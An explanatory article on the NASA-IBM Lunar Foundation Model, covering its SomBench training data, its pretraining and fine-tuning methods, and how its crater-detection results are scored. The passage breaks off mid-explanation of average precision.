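# The NASA-IBM Lunar Foundation Model for mapping craters, lava and possible ice on the Moon

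## What did NASA and IBM release, and for which tasks?

On 10 September 2026, NASA and IBM released the Lunar Foundation Model, an artificial-intelligence model of the Moon's surface that anyone can download. It takes in several kinds of map of the same ground, including photographs, elevation and slope. After extra training on a particular task, it uses them to produce a new map showing where the craters lie, where an unusual patch of lava begins and ends, or how favourable a spot near the pole is for ice. IBM (2026) announced it as "one of the first publicly available foundation models" for studying the Moon. IBM was right not to call it the first, since the technical paper on the model cites two earlier lunar models.

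The model is a file of weights, the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it trains. It is available on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. In *Multimodal-Multiresolution Foundation Model for Lunar Remote Sensing*, Fraccaro, Nyirjesy and colleagues (2026) describe how they built and tested it. They also released the code for adapting it to new tasks and the settings they used to train it.

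A second paper, *SomBench* (Patil, Nyirjesy and colleagues, 2026), describes the dataset, which aligns more than 30 layers of lunar data so that every layer of a map tile covers the same ground. The data come from ten instruments on three NASA missions and Japan's Kaguya. (IBM's press release counts nine instruments, but the paper lists ten by name.) SomBench holds about two million tiles for general training, plus small labelled sets for testing. Juan Bernabé-Moreno, who directs IBM Research Europe for Ireland and the UK, thinks the dataset may matter more than the model in the long run. "AI models get superseded by other models," he said in Engadget's *NASA and IBM made an AI model for exploring the Moon*. That seems plausible, because anyone who builds a better lunar model can train and test it on the same tiles.

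NASA lists the dataset in Amazon's registry of open data under a Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 licence, which permits any use that credits the source. The registry uses a new name, NASA Lunar FM Bench, for the dataset that both technical papers call SomBench. The terms for the model's weights are less clear from the announcements. IBM calls the model open source, but The Next Web's *IBM and NASA release an open-source lunar foundation model* pointed out that the two organisations had given no licence, size or architecture. The technical paper describes the architecture, but a team that wants to build on the weights would need to check the download page for the licence.

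The same 22 people wrote both papers. They work at IBM Research, the University of Alabama in Huntsville, three NASA centres (Goddard, Marshall and Ames), NASA headquarters, the SETI Institute, the Universities Space Research Association, Howard University and the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. Michael Barker, a specialist in lunar topography at Goddard, led the project jointly with IBM, and NASA funded it. One team built the model, the dataset and the tests, so the scores don't come from an independent evaluation.

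### What a foundation model is

The older way to make software that finds craters is to train a network on images in which people have marked the craters. That network finds only craters, so a team that then wants to outline lava flows has to start again with new labels.

Developers train a foundation model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, they hide pieces of a very large body of unlabelled data, and the network has to fill in the gaps. NASA's *Planet in a Program* (2026), an account of the two organisations' earlier work on Earth, traces the method to language models, which train by guessing words removed from a sentence. Rahul Ramachandran, who leads AI for science in NASA's data office at Marshall, explained there that his team cut satellite images into small patches and hid some of them. The filled-in patches are just a means of training the network, which can fill them well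 only if its weights have come to reflect regularities in the data. On the Moon, for example, a ring of steep ground in the slope map goes with a bowl in the elevation map.

The second part, fine-tuning, is short. The developers show the pretrained network a modest number of labelled examples of one task and adjust some or all of its weights until its output matches the labels. They expect the network to have learned most of what it needs during pretraining, so a few labels should be enough.

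The approach has worked on Earth at least some of the time. Bernabé-Moreno told NASA that the Earth model needed as few as 500 examples of flooded or burned land to detect such land worldwide. Outsiders also found uses that the developers had not planned. One group told Ramachandran's team that it had used the model to predict where locusts would breed in parts of Africa, after its earlier attempts had failed.

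To find out whether pretraining on lunar maps helps with lunar tasks, Fraccaro and colleagues also ran each test on existing models pretrained on everyday photographs and on a copy of their own model with no pretraining.

### Why lunar scientists wanted one

NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has circled the Moon since 2009. Patil and colleagues report that it has sent back nearly two petabytes (two million gigabytes) of data. Its sharper camera alone has taken almost three million images.

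Maps from different instruments are hard to use together because each team publishes them in its own projection, at its own resolution and with its own gaps. The sharpest images show about one metre of ground per pixel, while the gravity map from NASA's GRAIL mission has pixels 20 kilometres wide. One pixel of the gravity map covers the same area as about 400 million pixels of the sharpest images.

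Lighting is a different problem. The Moon has almost no air to scatter sunlight, so its shadows are black and hard-edged, and they shift over two Earth weeks of daylight. A crater that stands out under a low Sun can almost vanish under a high one. Patil and colleagues warn that the angle of Sun and camera can dominate the contrast in an image, so software trained on photographs alone may sort the ground by its lighting.

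Labels are also scarce, because an expert has to draw each one, and for some features only a handful of people in the world have tried. The test on unusual lava features, for instance, has only 100 labelled images for training, compared with the two million unlabelled tiles available for pretraining. This scarcity makes a method that needs few labels appealing.

IBM argues that scientists have until now had to choose between going through maps by hand and using models that each do only one task. The standard crater catalogue, which the planetary scientist S. J. Robbins published in 2019, records more than two million craters, all marked by hand. But it is meant to be complete only down to a diameter of one or two kilometres, and craters are far more numerous below that size.

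Patil and colleagues argue that earlier projects relied on one instrument or on a few hand-picked regions, so nobody could compare their methods fairly. A shared dataset with fixed tests addresses that problem whether or not the foundation model performs best. IBM makes a weaker criticism of the single-task models, saying that they have low resolution, need a lot of computing and can lack accuracy. The claim about resolution is too sweeping, because the ordinary image models in Fraccaro and colleagues' metre-scale crater test used the same sharp images as the new model.

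### The three tasks NASA put first

According to IBM Research's *A rough guide for going back to the Moon*, NASA chose three initial tasks for the general lunar model: mapping small craters, studying the Moon's volcanic history and looking for ice at the poles.

Artemis, NASA's programme for returning astronauts to the Moon, partly explains the choice. In April 2026 its second mission carried four people around the Moon, the first crewed flight there since 1972. The programme's long-term aim is a base where crews can live and do research, partly to prepare for Mars.

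#### Small craters

The Moon has no moving plates, wind or rain to erase craters, so they last for a very long time while impacts keep adding new ones. A densely cratered surface is therefore older than a sparsely cratered one, and geologists count craters to rank terrains by age. Small craters matter because young or small lava flows may have no large ones to count.

Small craters are also a danger to spacecraft. A pit ten metres across can tip over a lander but doesn't show on a map with 100-metre pixels. IBM says crater maps can help with choosing landing sites, avoiding steep slopes and boulders, and deciding where to build. NASA particularly wants to fill the mapping gaps near the poles. Crater floors there might offer water and shelter, and some high rims get nearly constant sunlight, which would suit solar panels.

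The model's developers set two crater tests, one on images with 100-metre pixels and the other on images with pixels of one to five metres. Only the higher-resolution test is directly relevant to the small craters missing from the catalogues. The labels for the 100-metre test come from Robbins's catalogue, so the model is tested on finding craters already mapped.

#### Irregular mare patches

The dark areas of the Moon visible to the naked eye are plains of old lava called maria (singular mare), from the Latin for "seas". By the usual account, which IBM Research summarises, an ocean of magma covered the young Moon for hundreds of millions of years. A crust formed as the magma cooled, lava occasionally broke through from below, and the eruptions died down about a billion years ago.

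Irregular mare patches are hard to reconcile with that account. They are small, oddly textured volcanic features with faint edges. The catalogue used for the model's test contains 2,623 outlines, and all but about a hundred fit within a square 256 metres wide. Some evidence suggests that the patches are much younger than a billion years. If so, the Moon's interior stayed hot enough to feed eruptions for much longer than the usual account allows, and geologists would have to explain how such a small body kept its heat.

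Barker told IBM Research that the ages of the patches "remain a matter of great debate," and argued that knowing more about where the patches are and what they are like would improve the chances of resolving it. An outline does not date a patch, but it gives geologists an area over which to count craters, and a full set of outlines would show whether the patches cluster in particular places.

Some of the publicity claimed more. IBM's press release calls the patches "changing regions" and says finding them is "strategic for future surface operations". Live Science's *Powerful new AI model will map the moon's surface in more detail* suggested that tracking volcanic activity would help missions avoid unstable ground. But the scientific argument is about when the patches formed, and Fraccaro and colleagues tested only whether the model can trace their edges. Neither is evidence that the ground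 is moving today.

#### Ice at the poles

The Moon's axis is almost upright relative to its path around the Sun, so at the poles the Sun never rises far above the horizon, and some crater floors never receive direct sunlight. Scientists call these places permanently shadowed regions. To find them, a computer uses an elevation map to calculate the horizon seen from each point and checks whether the Sun ever rises above it.

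Shadowed craters can be as cold as −246°C, according to IBM Research. Ice could survive for a very long time in the coldest of them, but sunlight would soon vaporize it on open ground. Comets and asteroids probably delivered much of the water, and the solar wind, a stream of particles from the Sun, may have made some by reacting with the soil.

Several instruments have found signs of water. In 1998 and 1999, NASA's Lunar Prospector measured neutrons from the surface and found extra hydrogen near the poles, which could be hydrogen in water. A NASA radar that flew on India's Chandrayaan-1 in 2008 picked up echoes that could come from ice inside 40 small northern craters, and NASA estimated that they might hold 600 million metric tons of it. SOFIA, NASA's now-retired flying observatory, found small amounts of water molecules stuck to grains of dust. According to IBM Research, NASA estimates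 that ordinary lunar soil holds at most about a third of a litre of water per cubic metre.

Crews at a lunar base could drink water from the ice or split it into oxygen and hydrogen for air and rocket fuel. Each tonne of ice they found would mean one tonne less to launch from Earth.

Planners have no map that shows where to dig for ice. Cameras capture little in permanent shadow, and the hydrogen map has pixels 15 kilometres wide. Scientists have therefore used temperature, shadow and slope to score how favourable each place is for ice in the top metre or so of soil. This score, called ice prospectivity, runs from 0 to 1. Fraccaro and colleagues trained the model to reproduce such a score. The ice task is quite unlike the other two because no one has dug up the polar soil to check the scores, whereas a person can look at a photograph to check whether the model has found a crater.

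### The lunar model in NASA's larger plan

The Moon model is part of a series. NASA and IBM want each of the five divisions of NASA's Science Mission Directorate to have its own foundation model. They work together under a Space Act Agreement, a type of contract NASA uses for partnerships. The table combines the plans NASA described in January 2026 with the September release.

| Division | Model | Status |
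|---|---|---|
| Earth Science | Prithvi, for the land surface | First version in late 2023, now in its second |
| Earth Science | Prithvi for Weather and Climate | Released |
| Heliophysics | Surya, for the Sun | Released in August 2025 |
| Planetary Science | NASA-IBM Lunar Foundation Model | Released on 10 September 2026 |
| Planetary Science | A Mars model | In planning |
| Astrophysics | None | No plan yet in January 2026 |
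| Biological and Physical Sciences | None | No plan yet in January 2026 |

Prithvi, Sanskrit for "Earth", is the reason to take the series seriously. By Ramachandran's count, people had downloaded its two land-surface versions 50,000 to 60,000 times by May 2025, which he took as a sign of extensive use. But downloads are a weak measure of scientific value, and NASA acknowledges that it is hard to know who uses the models and for what.

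The developers based the lunar model on TerraMind, an Earth-observation model that IBM built with the European Space Agency, because it can combine many types of data. They kept most of TerraMind's design and trained new weights from scratch on lunar data. Some news reports place the lunar model in the "Prithvi family", but it shares only a programme and some of the people with the Prithvi models, not the design.

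*Soma foundation model for multi modal lunar science using LRO datasets*, an abstract from an earlier stage of the project, describes a model built on data from the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter. The name "SomBench" presumably comes from "Soma". The released model also uses data from the Japanese and gravity missions and from Lunar Prospector, but the tasks in the abstract are the same, covering craters, volcanic features, and deposits of water and other volatile substances.

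In another progress report, the team called its model LunarFM, which is confusing now that a separate group has published a lunar model under that name. The team hoped its model would be a broad base on which other researchers could build their own tools, and listed possible uses including geologic mapping, the study of surface processes, evidence of water, hazards at landing sites and "anomalously young volcanic features". The released model has scores for only some of these uses. Fraccaro and colleagues did not test it on geologic mapping, and the only landing hazard they tested it on was craters.

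## How was the model trained, and how is it adapted to a new map?

NASA and IBM pretrained the model on map tiles from SomBench. The main run took less than three days on 16 graphics processors. To adapt the model to a new task, a user attaches a small network that produces the required output, such as boxes around craters, and trains it on labelled examples.

### The training tiles

Patil and colleagues made the SomBench tiles by cutting images from two kinds of camera on the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter into squares 512 pixels wide. The Wide Angle Camera (WAC) photographs broad strips of ground at about 100 metres per pixel. The Narrow Angle Camera (NAC) covers far less ground at about one metre per pixel.

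| | WAC tiles | NAC tiles |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tiles | 963,609 | 1,000,113 |
| Width on the ground | 51.2 km | 512 m |
| Ground per pixel | 100 m | 1 m |
| Source images | 54,080 pairs (visible and ultraviolet) | About 1,100 |
| Sharpest elevation map | 60 m per pixel | 3 m per pixel |

The WAC and NAC sets have almost the same number of tiles, but the WAC tiles would cover the Moon about 67 times if spread evenly. The NAC tiles would cover less than 1% of it even if none overlapped, and many do. The model therefore trained on most of the Moon at coarse resolution but only a small sample of it at high resolution.

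The NAC sample is small because Patil and colleagues wanted images that came with good elevation maps. They gathered 11,302 NAC images for SomBench but cut tiles from only 1,107. More than half of these, 675, show just ten sites that the orbiter photographed repeatedly under different lighting. The other 432 line up with elevation models that the camera team calculated from pairs of NAC images. Nearly every NAC tile therefore has elevation data at three metres per pixel. The global elevation map, at 60 metres per pixel, would cover the width of a tile with only about nine pixels.

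For each tile, the team's software cut the other maps to the same boundaries and adjusted their pixels so that the edges met. These maps show temperature, radar reflections, minerals, gravity, hydrogen and other properties. Where a map had no data for more than 90% of a tile, the software recorded that map as missing instead of filling in values. Several maps cover only areas near the poles, including those of hydrogen, permanent shadow and the depth at which ice would be stable. Fewer than 1% of the tiles have them, so the model had little polar data to learn from, although finding ice at the poles is one of its three main tasks.

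Only nine layers enter the model as images. For WAC tiles, these are visible light, ultraviolet light, elevation, slope and aspect (the compass direction a slope faces). For NAC tiles, they are the photograph, elevation, slope and aspect. Fraccaro and colleagues averaged each of the other layers they used over the whole tile, so the temperature of about 2,600 square kilometres of ground becomes a single number. The model therefore receives much less information than "more than 30 layers" suggests.

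It is unclear whether all of those layers were used in training. Fraccaro and colleagues include radar, permanent shadow and the mid-latitude mineral maps among the averaged inputs in their overview of the data, but their detailed list of inputs omits all three. Readers can check the training settings released with the model to find out whether radar influenced the weights.

IBM counts nine instruments and Patil and colleagues count ten, probably because Patil and colleagues count the WAC and NAC, which belong to one camera system, as two instruments. CTV News' *IBM NASA launch AI model to help map ice craters on Moon* credited the data to "nine instruments on four NASA missions", but Japan's space agency ran one of the four, Kaguya. The Next Web correctly wrote "four missions", without calling them all NASA missions.

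Patil and colleagues give the dataset's size as 42.5 terabytes, while Fraccaro and colleagues give about 53. Both teams count about 43 million files but describe different file formats, so they may have measured the same data packaged in two ways. They also report slightly different numbers of NAC images, 1,107 and 1,095. The breakdown into 675 and 432 adds up to the higher figure.

### Why the test ground is separate

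A fair test must use areas of the Moon that the model did not train on. Setting aside tiles at random, the usual method, would not ensure this, because the orbiter photographed the same places many times and the same crater can appear in dozens of tiles under slightly different light. Almost every test tile would have near-copies in the training data, so the model could score well by memorizing the terrain, a problem known as leakage.

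Patil and colleagues avoided it by splitting the data by location. A standard lunar map grid divides most of the surface into 90 zones, with a separate cap at each pole. They assigned each whole zone to training, validation (used to choose among saved versions of a model) or testing, and divided the polar caps by area. They discarded tiles that crossed a zone boundary. They used the same assignment for both cameras, so a crater in a NAC test tile can't appear in a WAC training tile.

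The target split was 80% training, 10% validation and 10% testing. Because zones contain different numbers of tiles, the actual shares were 78.3%, 12.0% and 9.7% for WAC, and 75.1%, 15.7% and 9.2% for NAC. NASA lists this as the final version of the dataset, so developers of later models can use the same split.

The 100-metre crater test takes all its images from the test zones. The metre-scale crater test uses images from six of the ten repeatedly photographed sites, and Patil and colleagues don't say which zones those six are in. They require test images drawn from the training collection to come from the test zones, but they prepared this set separately. The six sites supplied 357 of the 1,107 NAC images, or about a third, while the test zones hold only 9.2% of the NAC tiles. Unless those images produced unusually few tiles, the model probably trained on some of the same ground, though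 without the crater labels. Any overlap would favour the lunar model over the models it is compared with.

### Turning a map into codes

The model follows the design of TerraMind, the Earth-observation model. *TerraMind* (Jakubik, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model fills in a map by choosing which of several thousand standard codes best describes each hidden patch of ground, instead of predicting the exact value of every hidden pixel.

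The input is a square 256 pixels wide, taken from a corner of a tile. The model divides it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 256 patches for each map. A patch is 1.6 kilometres wide on a WAC image and 16 metres wide on a NAC image.

Each patch can enter the model in two forms, as raw pixel values and as a single integer code. The model multiplies the pixel values by a matrix of weights to get a list of 768 numbers, and looks up the code to get another list of 768 numbers. Jakubik and colleagues use the pixels to preserve fine detail and the codes to help the model learn how one kind of map relates to another.

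Fraccaro and colleagues call each kind of measurement a modality. They trained a separate network, called a tokenizer, to produce the codes for each of the nine modalities that enter as images. The first part of a tokenizer compresses a patch into five numbers and rounds each to one of a few allowed levels. The second part rebuilds the patch from the rounded numbers. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt patch, so the five numbers come to hold the information most useful for rebuilding it.

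The rounding method comes from Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues (2023), in *Finite Scalar Quantization*. For a number *z* with five allowed levels, it works like this:

1. Calculate 2 × tanh(*z*). The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so the result lies between −2 and 2.
2. Round to the nearest integer. The possible results are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2.

If *z* is 0.8, for example, tanh(*z*) is about 0.66, the result of the first step is 1.33, and the rounded value is 1. The lunar tokenizers allow eight levels for each of the first three numbers, six for the fourth and five for the fifth. The number of possible combinations is

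8 × 8 × 8 × 6 × 5 = 15,360,

and each combination is one code.

An older method, vector quantization, has the network learn its own list of codes. Mentzer and colleagues point out that as the list grows, many of its codes go unused. With fixed levels, their models used nearly all the codes and scored only 0.5% to 3% worse on image tasks. Jakubik and colleagues rebuilt images equally well with both methods but found the fixed levels easier to train. Fraccaro and colleagues kept the fixed levels.

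Codes lose detail. One of 15,360 codes carries less than 14 bits of information, while a patch of a NAC image has 256 separate brightness values. A pit two or three metres wide could easily disappear from the code but would still be in the pixels. Jakubik and colleagues accept the loss because they mainly want similar patches to get the same code. Fraccaro and colleagues add that exact pixels are a poor target on the Moon, where much of an image's fine detail comes from noise and lighting.

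Everyday photographs had a small, indirect influence at this stage. To judge how well a tokenizer had rebuilt a patch, Fraccaro and colleagues compared its pixels with those of the original. They also compared how a small network responded to the two versions, and that network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

### Predicting the hidden codes

The main model has an encoder, which processes the visible data, and a decoder, which predicts the hidden codes. Both are transformers with 12 layers. Each layer updates the numbers for each patch by mixing in numbers from other patches, in proportions it calculates. The encoder is a standard size called ViT-B, with about 86 million weights.

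At every training step, the software selects some patches and codes as input and a separate set of codes as targets. It draws each modality's share of the input from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random fractions that add up to one. For a WAC tile, one draw might make the input 60% elevation, 30% visible light and 10% slope, with nothing from the other modalities. A second draw sets the shares for the targets. The model therefore often trains with whole maps missing, which should help when a user has only a photograph.

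For each target, the decoder assigns a probability to every possible code. The training software then calculates a penalty called the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −ln(probability given to the correct code).

The loss is 0.69 if the model gives the correct code a probability of 50%, 4.6 if it gives it 1%, and ln(15,360), or about 9.64, if it spreads its probability evenly over all 15,360 codes. After each step, the software adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the average loss.

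Some maps are much easier to predict than others. On Earth data, Jakubik and colleagues' base model reached a loss of 2.19 for elevation and 7.84 for one type of radar, compared with 9.68 for random guessing. These losses mean the model typically gave the correct code a probability of about 11% for elevation and about 0.04% for that type of radar. Fraccaro and colleagues don't report these losses for the Moon, so there is no direct measure of how well the lunar model learned each modality.

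The model also receives the averaged values as codes, but these don't require an image tokenizer. Fraccaro and colleagues divided the range of each quantity into intervals and gave each interval a label. For instance, a longitude of 87.49° falls in the interval from 87.25° to 87.50°, which is about 7.6 kilometres wide at the Moon's equator.

### Telling the model where the Sun was

Fraccaro and colleagues made two main changes to adapt TerraMind's method to the Moon. One was to give the model the lighting conditions of each image.

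A 100-metre cliff on flat ground casts a shadow about 58 metres long when the Sun is 30 degrees from overhead, and about 570 metres long when the Sun is 80 degrees from overhead. Two photographs of the same ground can therefore look very different. A model that has only the photographs must infer from the pixels whether a dark area is shadow or dark rock.

The position of the Sun is already on record for every image the orbiter took, so there is no need for the model to guess it. Fraccaro and colleagues supply eight numbers with each tile:

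- the angle at which sunlight strikes the ground (the incidence angle)
- the angle from which the camera views it (the emission angle)
- the angle between the Sun and the camera (the phase angle)
- the compass direction of the Sun
- the latitude and longitude of the point directly beneath the Sun
- the latitude and longitude of the tile's centre.

TerraMind already took coordinates as an input, and the lunar model adds the Sun and camera angles. The earlier abstract, *Soma foundation model for multi modal lunar science using LRO datasets*, also describes accounting for these angles. Including them makes good physical sense, but Fraccaro and colleagues have not trained a version without them, so nobody knows how much they help.

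### Training at both scales

The other change was to train on WAC and NAC tiles together. At each step, each of the 16 processors handled a batch of 96 tiles from either the WAC or the NAC, for a total of 1,536. Most steps included tiles from both cameras. The software then averaged the corrections from all the processors and applied them to a single set of weights.

However, no training example combines NAC and WAC images, so the model never had to predict a sharp NAC image from a WAC image of the same crater, or the reverse. Fraccaro and colleagues argue that training at one scale at a time prevents a model from learning how regional context and metre-scale detail limit one another. Their model can learn this only indirectly, through the shared weights and the averaged values attached to NAC tiles.

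A technique called FlexiViT lets users change the patch size without repeating the pretraining. It resizes the matrix that converts pixels into the list of 768 numbers. For their own tests, Fraccaro and colleagues used patches eight pixels wide. A 256-pixel image then has 32 rows of 32 patches, or 1,024 in all, and each NAC patch spans eight metres of ground. Smaller patches help to locate small features but need more computing, because a transformer compares pairs of patches, and four times as many patches make 16 times as many pairs.

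The final pretraining run lasted 150,000 steps on 16 Nvidia H100 processors and used about 1,100 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one processor working for an hour). It processed about 230 million tile samples, so it used each training tile roughly 150 times.

That is a small amount of computing for a foundation model. Jakubik and colleagues report 9,216 GPU-hours for the base version of TerraMind, based on 12 days on 32 A100 processors, though elsewhere in the paper they give the time as six days. The A100 is an older and slower chip, which accounts for part of the difference. The lunar figure also leaves out the nine tokenizers and any trial runs. Jakubik and colleagues put the total for all of TerraMind's pretraining experiments at about 30,000 GPU-hours. Even so, many university groups could repeat the final lunar run if they could store the data.

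### What the model could fill in

Before testing the model on real tasks, Fraccaro and colleagues checked what it had learned by giving it some maps of a place and having it generate others. They showed a few examples but did not systematically measure the quality of the generated maps.

In the easiest trial, the model generated maps of slope and aspect from elevation. They closely matched the real maps at both scales, including the crater rims and the directions of ridges. This is reassuring but not impressive, since ordinary software can calculate slope and aspect directly from elevation.

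They then gave the model an elevation map and the position of the Sun, and had it generate the photograph. They tested one location under two lighting conditions. Under a moderately low Sun, the result was close to the real image. Under a very low Sun, it did not match the real image pixel for pixel, but the shadows fell on the correct side of the terrain. The model had evidently learned to use the Sun's angles to some extent, but one location isn't enough to tell how reliably it does so.

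The hardest trial started from a single WAC photograph and generated everything else, one map at a time, with each new map added to the input for the next. An early mistake can therefore spread to later maps. Craters and ridges generally appeared in the right places, and some averaged values, such as gravity and roughness, came close to the real ones. Two kinds of error stood out:

- **Height.** In one example, the elevation map had the right shape at the wrong height. The model put the crater in the right place, but the whole landscape was too high or too low. Fraccaro and colleagues often saw this.
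- **Position.** The latitude and longitude were frequently wrong by tens of degrees. On the Moon, an error of 20 degrees of latitude is about 600 kilometres.

The limits of photographs explain both errors. Shadows reveal the shape of a crater, but they carry almost no information about its height above the Moon's average surface or which of many similar plains it lies on. Similarly, when TerraMind generated elevation from satellite images of Earth, the shapes were very accurate, but the average error in height was 216 metres.

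Fraccaro and colleagues conclude that the model has no reliable coordinate frame and that nobody should use the maps it generates as scientific data. They think fine-tuning could, in principle, teach it absolute positions. Until someone shows that this works, users should take heights and coordinates from the original maps.

IBM Research wrote that a lunar model like this one could produce a sharper map of the Moon's temperatures. A team would first have to fine-tune the released weights on detailed temperature maps, because the pretraining data gave temperature only as an average over each tile.

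### Adapting the model to a task

To adapt the model, a developer keeps the encoder and replaces the decoder with a task head, a smaller network that turns the encoder's output into an answer. Fraccaro and colleagues used a different head for each kind of answer. The crater head draws boxes around craters and gives each box a confidence score. The head for irregular mare patches marks every pixel as inside or outside a patch, and the head for ice prospectivity gives every pixel a number.

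The head always starts untrained and learns from the labelled examples. The developer can choose how much of the encoder to train with it.

**Full fine-tuning** adjusts all the encoder's weights. This gives the model the most freedom to fit the new task, but with few examples it can overwrite what the model learned in pretraining. Fraccaro and colleagues reduced that risk by making the lower layers learn more slowly. For craters, each layer learned at 65% of the speed of the layer above it. These reductions multiply over the 12 layers, so the layer nearest the input learned at less than 1% of the speed of the top one.

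With a **frozen encoder**, the pretrained weights stay fixed and training updates only the head. This option takes the least compute, but it works only if the encoder's output already contains the information the task needs.

**LoRA**, short for low-rank adaptation, lies between the two. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds small matrices that change how the encoder behaves. Consider one of the encoder's weight matrices, *W*, with 768 rows and 768 columns. Full fine-tuning would adjust

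768 × 768 = 589,824 weights.

LoRA leaves *W* alone and adds the product of two thin matrices. *B* has 768 rows and 16 columns, and *A* has 16 rows and 768 columns. Together they have

(768 × 16) + (16 × 768) = 24,576 weights,

which is one twenty-fourth as many. The number 16 is the rank. The adapted layer uses

*W* + 2 × *BA*

in place of *W*. The 2 comes from a setting of 32 that Fraccaro and colleagues chose, divided by the rank. Multiplying *B* by *A* gives a full 768-by-768 matrix, so LoRA can change every entry of the combined matrix. But it can't change them independently, since all the changes have to be combinations of just 16 patterns. With few labels this restriction can be useful, because it leaves the model less room to memorise the examples.

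Fraccaro and colleagues added such pairs throughout the encoder, including to some larger matrices. IBM Research reports that LoRA left 90% of the base model's weights frozen. But LoRA freezes all the original weights, so the other 10% may be the added matrices and the task head.

A user can also leave out maps used in pretraining or add new kinds of map. Each map has its own layer for converting patches into numbers, so a new map needs a new layer, which starts without pretraining. The ice test relies on such new layers because most of its eight input maps were not used as images in pretraining.

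### How Fraccaro and colleagues set up the tests

Fraccaro and colleagues ran all four tests in an open toolkit from IBM Research. *TerraTorch* (2025) describes it as a way to pair any pretrained network with different task heads. The toolkit let them swap encoders while keeping the rest of a test largely the same. Within each test, every model had the same labelled examples, split and measure of success. The team also rotated and flipped the training images, which gives up to eight versions of each.

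The researchers compared the lunar model with baselines, which are existing models they trained on the same tasks. Convolutional networks slide small filters across an image, while transformers compare patches of the image with one another.

| Model | Design | Pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Convolutional | ImageNet photographs |
| ConvNeXt-B | Convolutional | ImageNet photographs |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | Convolutional | ImageNet photographs |
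| ViT-B MAE | Transformer | ImageNet photographs |
| SwinV2-B | Transformer | ImageNet photographs |
| DaViT-B | Transformer | ImageNet photographs |
| ResNet-50, random start | Convolutional | None |
| Lunar model, random start | Transformer | None |

For irregular mare patches, the researchers added two networks designed to outline objects, DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer. NASA and IBM chose SwinV2-B as the comparison for the percentages in their publicity.

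The last row of the table is the random-initialisation control, a copy of the lunar model with no pretraining. If the pretrained model beats the photograph models but this copy does not, pretraining on lunar data is the likely reason. If the copy also beats them, the model's design must account for some of the advantage.

The comparison isn't perfectly even. Fraccaro and colleagues used the slower learning in the lower layers of their pretrained model, while every baseline learned at one speed throughout. They describe the slower learning as standard for transformers pretrained by filling in hidden patches. ViT-B MAE is one of these, so its scores may be lower than they would have been with the same treatment. In the ice test, the lunar model also processes each of the eight maps separately, whereas the baselines get all of them stacked together like the colour channels of a photograph.

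Scores depend partly on chance, because a random number called the seed determines the head's starting weights and the order of the training examples. Fraccaro and colleagues therefore trained each model five times with different seeds (three times for one additional ice experiment) and reported the average score and its spread. They advise against ranking two models when their scores differ by less than the spread. The spread doesn't account for chance in the choice of test images, because all five runs use the same test set. For irregular mare patches, that set has only ten images.

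## How well does it find craters?

On images with 100-metre pixels, the lunar model finds craters somewhat better than the ordinary image models Fraccaro and colleagues tested alongside it. On images with pixels of one to five metres, which show the small craters missing from the catalogues, it ties with the best of those models. IBM's figure of "nearly 19%" comes from the 100-metre test and matches the lunar model's largest lead on any measure in that test.

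### How people catalogue craters

Robbins made his catalogue by searching the whole Moon by eye several times. According to Patil and colleagues, he worked mainly from WAC images, traced each rim in mapping software, and fitted a standard centre and diameter to it. In difficult lighting, he could check a rim against elevation maps.

| Diameter | Craters in the catalogue |
|---|---|
| 20 km or more | 6,972 |
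| 5 km or more | about 83,000 |
| 1 km or more | 1,296,879 |
| All sizes | 2,033,574 |

Robbins's catalogue has about 16 times as many craters over one kilometre wide as over five. If the same ratio held between 200 metres and one kilometre, the Moon would have about 20 million craters over 200 metres wide. Marking them by hand would take ten times as much work as Robbins's catalogue did. The catalogue includes about 737,000 craters less than a kilometre wide, but it is incomplete at that size.

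People also disagree about what counts as a crater. Later impacts wear down old craters until only a faint dip remains, and one geologist will mark a dip that another leaves out. *Vision-Language Model for Accurate Crater Detection* (2026) cites a finding by Robbins and others that manual counts can vary by up to 40%.

This matters for judging software, because the "right answers" in a crater test are one person's or one team's marks. Suppose one expert marks 100 craters, and another marks 60 of the same craters and no others. A program that copied the second expert perfectly would miss 40% of the first expert's craters. For their metre-scale test, Patil and colleagues had people go over each area twice and merged the two sets of marks. They don't report how well the two sets agreed, which would have given some idea of what score a person could get.

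### Earlier detectors

Early crater-finding programs detected edges in photographs. They worked poorly with rugged ground, changing light and varied crater shapes, and most researchers now use neural networks instead. Tewari and colleagues, for example, trained one on photographs, elevation and slope together. Another network, YOLOLens, sharpens images as part of the search for craters.

YOLOLens took two years to produce a global catalogue, *LU5M812TGT*, of craters down to 0.4 kilometres in diameter. Its makers describe the network's accuracy as "unparalleled". If the catalogue is reliable, the gap that NASA wants to fill starts at around 400 metres rather than at one or two kilometres. A ten-metre pit, which could tip over a lander, is still 40 times smaller than the smallest craters in the catalogue.

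Fraccaro and colleagues cite YOLOLens but did not test it or any other specialised crater detector. They compared the lunar model only with general image models, so their results can show which network is the best starting point for building a crater detector, but not whether the lunar model beats the best detector already in use. Comparing published scores wouldn't settle that either, because each team uses its own images, labels and rules for what counts as a match.

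### How the scoring works

The crater head is Faster R-CNN, a widely used object-detection network. It starts with many candidate boxes in preset sizes, which range from 4 to 96 pixels in the metre-scale test. It then selects the boxes that seem to contain a crater, adjusts their edges, and ranks them by confidence. Fraccaro and colleagues raised the limit to 600 boxes per image because some lunar images contain so many craters.

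To decide whether a box matches a real crater, the scoring software calculates the intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = area that the two boxes share ÷ total area that they cover.

A crater one kilometre wide spans ten pixels on a WAC image, so its label is a box of 10 by 10 pixels. If the model draws a box of the same size but two pixels too far to the right, the boxes share 8 × 10 = 80 pixels. Together they cover 100 + 100 − 80 = 120 pixels, so the IoU is 80 ÷ 120, or about 0.67.

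That box counts as a success at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.75. At 0.75, a box of the right size can be off by at most a seventh of its width if the error is only horizontal or only vertical. That allows about 1.4 pixels for this crater, but less than 0.6 of a pixel for a crater four pixels wide.

The software then goes through the model's boxes from the most confident to the least. At each success, it works out the precision, which is the share of boxes so far that were right. Suppose an image has four real craters and the model draws four boxes, which turn out to be right, right, wrong and right. The precision at the three successes is 1, 1 and 0.75. The model never found the fourth crater, so that one scores 0. The average precision is

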